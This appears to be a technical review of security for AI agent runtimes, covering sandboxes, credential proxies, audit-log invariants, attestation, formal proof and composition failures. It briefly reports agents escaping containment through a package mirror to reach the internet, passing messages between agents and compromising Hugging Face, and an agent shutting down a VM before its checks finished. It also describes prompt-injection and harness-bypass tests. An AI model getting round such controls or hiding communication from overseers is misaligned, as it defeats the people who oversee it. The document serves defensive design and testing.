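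The TCB is the host application, Agentao's enforcement code and the operating system. Agentao enforces its restrictions in the software that runs the tools, with an optional sandbox for shell commands. Without the sandbox, Agentao checks the text of a command but can't limit what the command does once it has started.

In one of the three example uses, a rule outside the model still depends on the model. An agent drafts replies to customers' support requests, and the host lets it send a reply only if a confidence value is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that value as an argument to the call. A customer could plant an instruction in a support request to try to make the model report 0.95. It would be better for the host to check something it can verify itself, such as whether the reply follows an approved template.

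The examples show how developers can use Agentao, but they don't test it against attacks, and the paper contains no quantitative evaluation. Its claims are suitably modest. Jin and colleagues promise no formal guarantee and present the system as a way to make agents easier to govern and inspect.

### Designs and products against the eight requirements

The table compares the three research systems with two deployed products, using their developers' published documents. "Not stated" means the document doesn't describe the feature, though the product may still have it.

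| Requirement | AgentKernel (design) | AgenticOS (design) | Agentao (code) | Microsoft Azure SRE Agent | AWS AgentCore Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Limits on each tool's processes | Separate capsules | Optional sandbox for shell commands | MicroVM per agent | MicroVM per session |
| Mediated network | List of addresses per tool run | All traffic through the gateway | Checks on tool calls only | Default denial, enforced outside the microVM | Customer sets the rules |
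| Credentials out of reach | Agent's signing key only | Held by the gateway | Not stated | Yes, through a proxy | Partly; code can read the agent's AWS credentials |
| Bounded delegation | Helper gets a subset | Not stated | Helper's tool calls face the same checks | Bounded by the caller's role; helpers not stated | Advice to customers; helpers not stated |
| Task-specific permission | Per tool run | Manifest per task | Modes and host rules | Credentials per call; a person approves changes | Customer's policies |
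| Data-flow control | Labels on inputs and memories | Labels checked at outputs | Redaction, no labels | Secret removal in pilot | Optional content screening; labels not stated |
| Trustworthy record | Signed traces | Hash-chained log | Append-only log if enabled | Not stated | API calls and commands, matched by request number |
| Reliable stop | Pauses violating processes; cancels helpers' cards | Can revoke permissions | Cancels tools that support it | Not stated | Ends the microVM with the session |

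The designs fill more cells than the products do, but a design can fill a cell by describing something nobody has built. Microsoft's account is more useful because it separates what runs in production from the secret removal the company is piloting and the action-scoring guard it is still building. It also gives examples of gaps the company has only recently closed.

AWS enforces a strong boundary around each microVM but leaves most of what happens inside to the customer. File permissions inside the microVM have no effect because the agent is the only user. Each microVM also contains a local management service that can give code a shell, so AWS advises customers to keep agents from reaching it. A harness managed by AWS adds no further boundary. AWS's set-up tool creates permissions that AWS calls unsuitable for production, so customers who keep them give the agent far too much access.

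NVIDIA's design for company agents, which the table leaves out, is strongest on delegation and records, while NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox covers files and the network. A company that used both would still have to show that together they cover every route.

### Attacking the whole product

A test of one component can't find a route that goes around it, so testing a runtime also requires attacking the complete product. Contestants did this publicly in May 2026 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest that added a category for coding agents. According to Rashidi, the rules required them to exploit a flaw in the agent during ordinary use, through something they controlled, such as a web page or repository. Tricking the model counted only if the attack crossed a security boundary, and attacks that needed an unsafe mode didn't count.

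Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A single bug in how Codex handled its input earned $40,000, and two separate entries broke Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendors already knew about. The contest shows that skilled people could get through the boundaries of well-known products in ordinary use, but not how many flaws remain, because contestants stop when they have one that wins.

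A builder can make a harder test by removing the model and giving testers full control of the sandbox. The security claim covers this situation because it must hold whatever the model outputs. Testers should try to cause forbidden effects, such as connecting to an outside server, and try every service they can reach. Microsoft ends its account with five questions for builders, who can easily turn them into tests for the coding agent.

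| Question for the builder | A test |
|---|---|
| Can the agent inspect, change or bypass the machinery that controls it? | Try to read the harness's code and replace its policy file from inside the sandbox |
| Can it get the same effect by another route? | Block `git push`, then try the code host's web interface and a script |
| How can sensitive data get in or out? | Put a marked fake secret in a file and search for it in prompts, memory, logs and branches |
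| Can the platform trace each effect to a person, an authority and the evidence behind it? | Give an investigator one branch and ask who requested it, and why |
| Does the action stop when evidence is missing? | Switch off the logging service halfway through the safety checks |

The last test reproduces the failure in which Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after three of five checks.

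A clean result supports only a limited claim. If *n* independent attempts all fail to get through, then with 95% confidence the true success rate for attempts of that kind is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 attempts all fail, that supports an estimated success rate below about one in 1,000. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of attack that weren't tried, so a test needs people or agents who keep inventing new ones.

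### Checking the rules while the system runs

Tests before release go out of date when someone adds a tool or changes a network rule. An invariant is a statement that should always hold, and a program can keep checking it. Jin and colleagues state one for Agentao. Every tool call that runs must leave three events in the log in the right order:

decision ≺ start ≺ end,

where ≺ means "comes before". A program can search the log for a call that started without a decision. It can't find an action that bypassed Agentao and left no event.

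Comparing two independent records catches more. For example, the code host's list of branches can be checked against the monitor's list of allowed pushes. Each branch an agent created should match one allowed push. If a branch has no match, either the agent found another route or a log is faulty. For OpenAI's package mirror, a useful invariant would have been that the mirror contacts only approved package registries. Agents probably broke that rule on 26 May, when they first reached the internet through the mirror, more than six weeks before they compromised Hugging Face.

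A builder can also schedule small attacks. If a harmless program inside the sandbox tries a forbidden connection every hour, a change that accidentally opens the network will set off an alarm within the hour. These checks cover only the rules somebody thought to write down, but they are still worth having because several of the failures in July broke rules that would have been easy to state.

### What attestation adds

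A user of a hosted runtime may want evidence that the host is running the tested software. With hardware attestation, the host's hardware records a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs that fingerprint. The user then compares it with the fingerprint of the tested version.

A matching fingerprint is useful only if the user knows what software it identifies. AgenticOS therefore requires reproducible builds, which let an outside auditor compile the published source code and get exactly the same program. The auditor can then link the running system to its source code and tests.

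Attestation doesn't show that software is correct, because a program with a serious bug still has a valid fingerprint. AgenticOS fingerprints a capsule's initial state, so a later attack that changes memory wouldn't change the fingerprint. Attestation also doesn't cover services outside the measured system. OpenAI's containers could all have passed attestation while the package mirror next to them carried messages between agents.

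### What a proof of seL4 covers

Formal proof can rule out whole classes of bugs, where a test can only fail to find one. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that this code does only what its specification allows:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

If the specification doesn't allow a program to write to memory without permission, no sequence of system calls can make the kernel allow such a write. Later proofs showed that a suitably configured seL4 prevents programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission.

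The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level assembly were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The confidentiality proofs leave out timing, so one program might still signal to another by changing how fast the machine runs, much as Lampson described. These assumptions require far less trust than a whole conventional kernel does.

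Suppose a builder runs the coding agent on seL4 and gives its sandbox one connection, to an egress proxy. seL4's proof would support the claim that the sandbox can't bypass the proxy, but it wouldn't cover the proxy's own code or show that the policy is sensible. If the policy let the agent's branch start a build with access to the deployment keys, seL4 would still enforce it.

Proving the policy correct would require a formal statement of what the developer wanted, and a sentence about empty date fields isn't formal enough. Zhao and colleagues want proofs for the Ghost Kernel, critical parts of the Logic Shutter and some of Weaver's checks, but consider a complete proof from the Manifest to the agent's behaviour difficult. They rely on restricting what code can do, because no program can work out the purpose of every possible piece of code.

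A larger runtime is also harder to verify. The proof of seL4 and the tools behind it took about 20 person-years, and the kernel that Son built for agents has over 20 times as many lines as seL4. Automated proving could greatly reduce this work, but it wouldn't reduce the number of assumptions a proof needs. It makes sense to start with small parts that everything else depends on, such as the code that decides whether a credential may leave the proxy.

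### How two sound parts make an unsound whole

Even if every component were proved correct, the system could fail because of how they interact. Suppose a sandbox satisfies the rule "connect only to the package mirror", and the mirror satisfies the rule "fetch packages for any internal client". Hostile code in the sandbox could then reach the internet by requesting an attacker's "package" through the mirror, without either component breaking its rule. The sandbox's rule is adequate only if the mirror gives the code no route to the internet, and the mirror's rule is adequate only if its clients are friendly.

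AWS documents a simpler case, in which a customer puts a gateway in front of an agent to check who is calling and screen the requests. The runtime behind the gateway also checks callers, but if it accepts direct calls from anyone with valid credentials, those calls skip the gateway's rules even though both components work as designed. To prevent this, the customer has to configure the runtime to accept calls only from the gateway.

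Permitted operations can combine in the same way. Zhao and colleagues describe a chain in which an agent fetches internal data, has a model summarise it, writes the summary to an approved document and uploads the document. The Manifest may allow each step, even though together they send private data out. AgenticOS would look for such chains before the agent starts and track labels while it runs.

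Combining defences has a similar difficulty, because they often share information. In AgentKernel, a false identity can give a message too much trust, which gives a memory the wrong label, which can then make a tool's list of permissions too broad. The paper describes its layers as independent but later acknowledges that their outcomes aren't. It does claim that each layer rechecks what it receives from the one before, so there are several chances to catch a mistake. Nobody has measured how often the rechecks would catch one.

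Anyone claiming that a whole runtime is secure therefore needs to write down each component's assumptions and give evidence that the other components satisfy them. Anyone who had written "the mirror's clients are friendly" beside "the mirror's clients run hostile code" would have seen that the first assumption was wrong.

### The combinations nobody has tested

Research on these components has grown quickly and separately. In a July 2026 review, Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the security of agent execution into 17 categories. Five papers are on isolation, six on access control, and two on flaws where something changes after it is checked but before it is used. Eight categories contain only one paper each. Of the 39 papers, 31 date from 2025 or 2026.

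None of the isolation and access-control papers tests its system against one from the other group on a shared set of attacks. Five systems and six systems make 30 possible pairs, so a builder who can afford only one kind of defence has no direct comparison to go on, and a builder who wants both doesn't know how much the second would add. Rashidi identifies several other gaps between the groups:

- No isolation or access-control paper in the review tests its own defence against the tricks that ShellSieve found for getting around lists of forbidden commands.
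- A file can change after an agent has checked it, and a tool's description can change after a user has approved the tool. Checking again just before use might help with both, but the two groups of researchers don't cite each other.
- One benchmark records agents taking harmless-looking actions that nobody requested. Nobody has replayed those actions through an access-control system to see how many it would stop.

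Testing existing access-control systems against ShellSieve's tricks and the unrequested actions would take fairly little work, because researchers have already collected both. Linking the work on changing files with the work on changing tool descriptions would take more effort, because it needs a formal model that covers both. A good experiment on isolation and access control would run the same attacks with neither defence, with each one alone, and with both. Red Hat's July test of a microVM and OpenShell was a small version of this, but it left out the case with neither defence and used two attacks chosen to suit the argument.

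The counts are rough because the search wasn't exhaustive and each paper went into one category even if it belonged in several. The isolation group is also mixed, since one of its five papers is about letting a person take over from an agent and another is about saving and restoring a sandbox quickly. Information-flow control has no category, although it includes CaMeL and FIDES, which are among the best-tested defences in the field. These problems probably don't change the main finding, because the lack of a comparison between two large groups is hard to overlook.

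### Could an inspector check a runtime?

Regulators and customers will want to know whether a runtime meets some standard, so they need requirements that an inspector can test. NIST's definition of an agent system has the right scope because it includes the software around the model. But NIST hasn't yet published its guide to agent identity, so a company can't follow it and ask an inspector to confirm the result.

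An inspector could already check some of what NIST wants for agent identity. The code host's records show whether an agent has its own identity. To test revocation, the inspector can cancel a credential and time how long it keeps working. Least privilege is much harder to check, because somebody has to decide what access the task needed, and two competent inspectors might disagree about whether fixing a date bug requires access to a customer's record.

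In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a reference architecture to make such claims comparable across products. It separates policy and authority from the running of agents, and products could then declare which parts of the architecture they satisfy. The rule that a delegated task never carries more authority than the original is precise enough to test. The document is a draft proposal, and Sharma and Shah don't claim that systems built this way perform better.

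Any certificate would also have to apply to a specific configuration. Two companies could use the same AWS service, one with a restricted network and narrow permissions, the other with the permissions the setup tool created. A certificate for AWS's isolation would be accurate for both, but the second company's customers would learn very little from it about their risk.

An inspection would also go out of date quickly, because a tool server can expand what it offers after approval, as Microsoft found, and a new model may find a flaw that earlier ones missed. It would need to be repeated after any change to the tools, policy, network or model, which for many companies means every few weeks. Only automated tests and continuous checks could keep up, so an inspector's time is probably best spent checking whether a company has them and acts when they fail.
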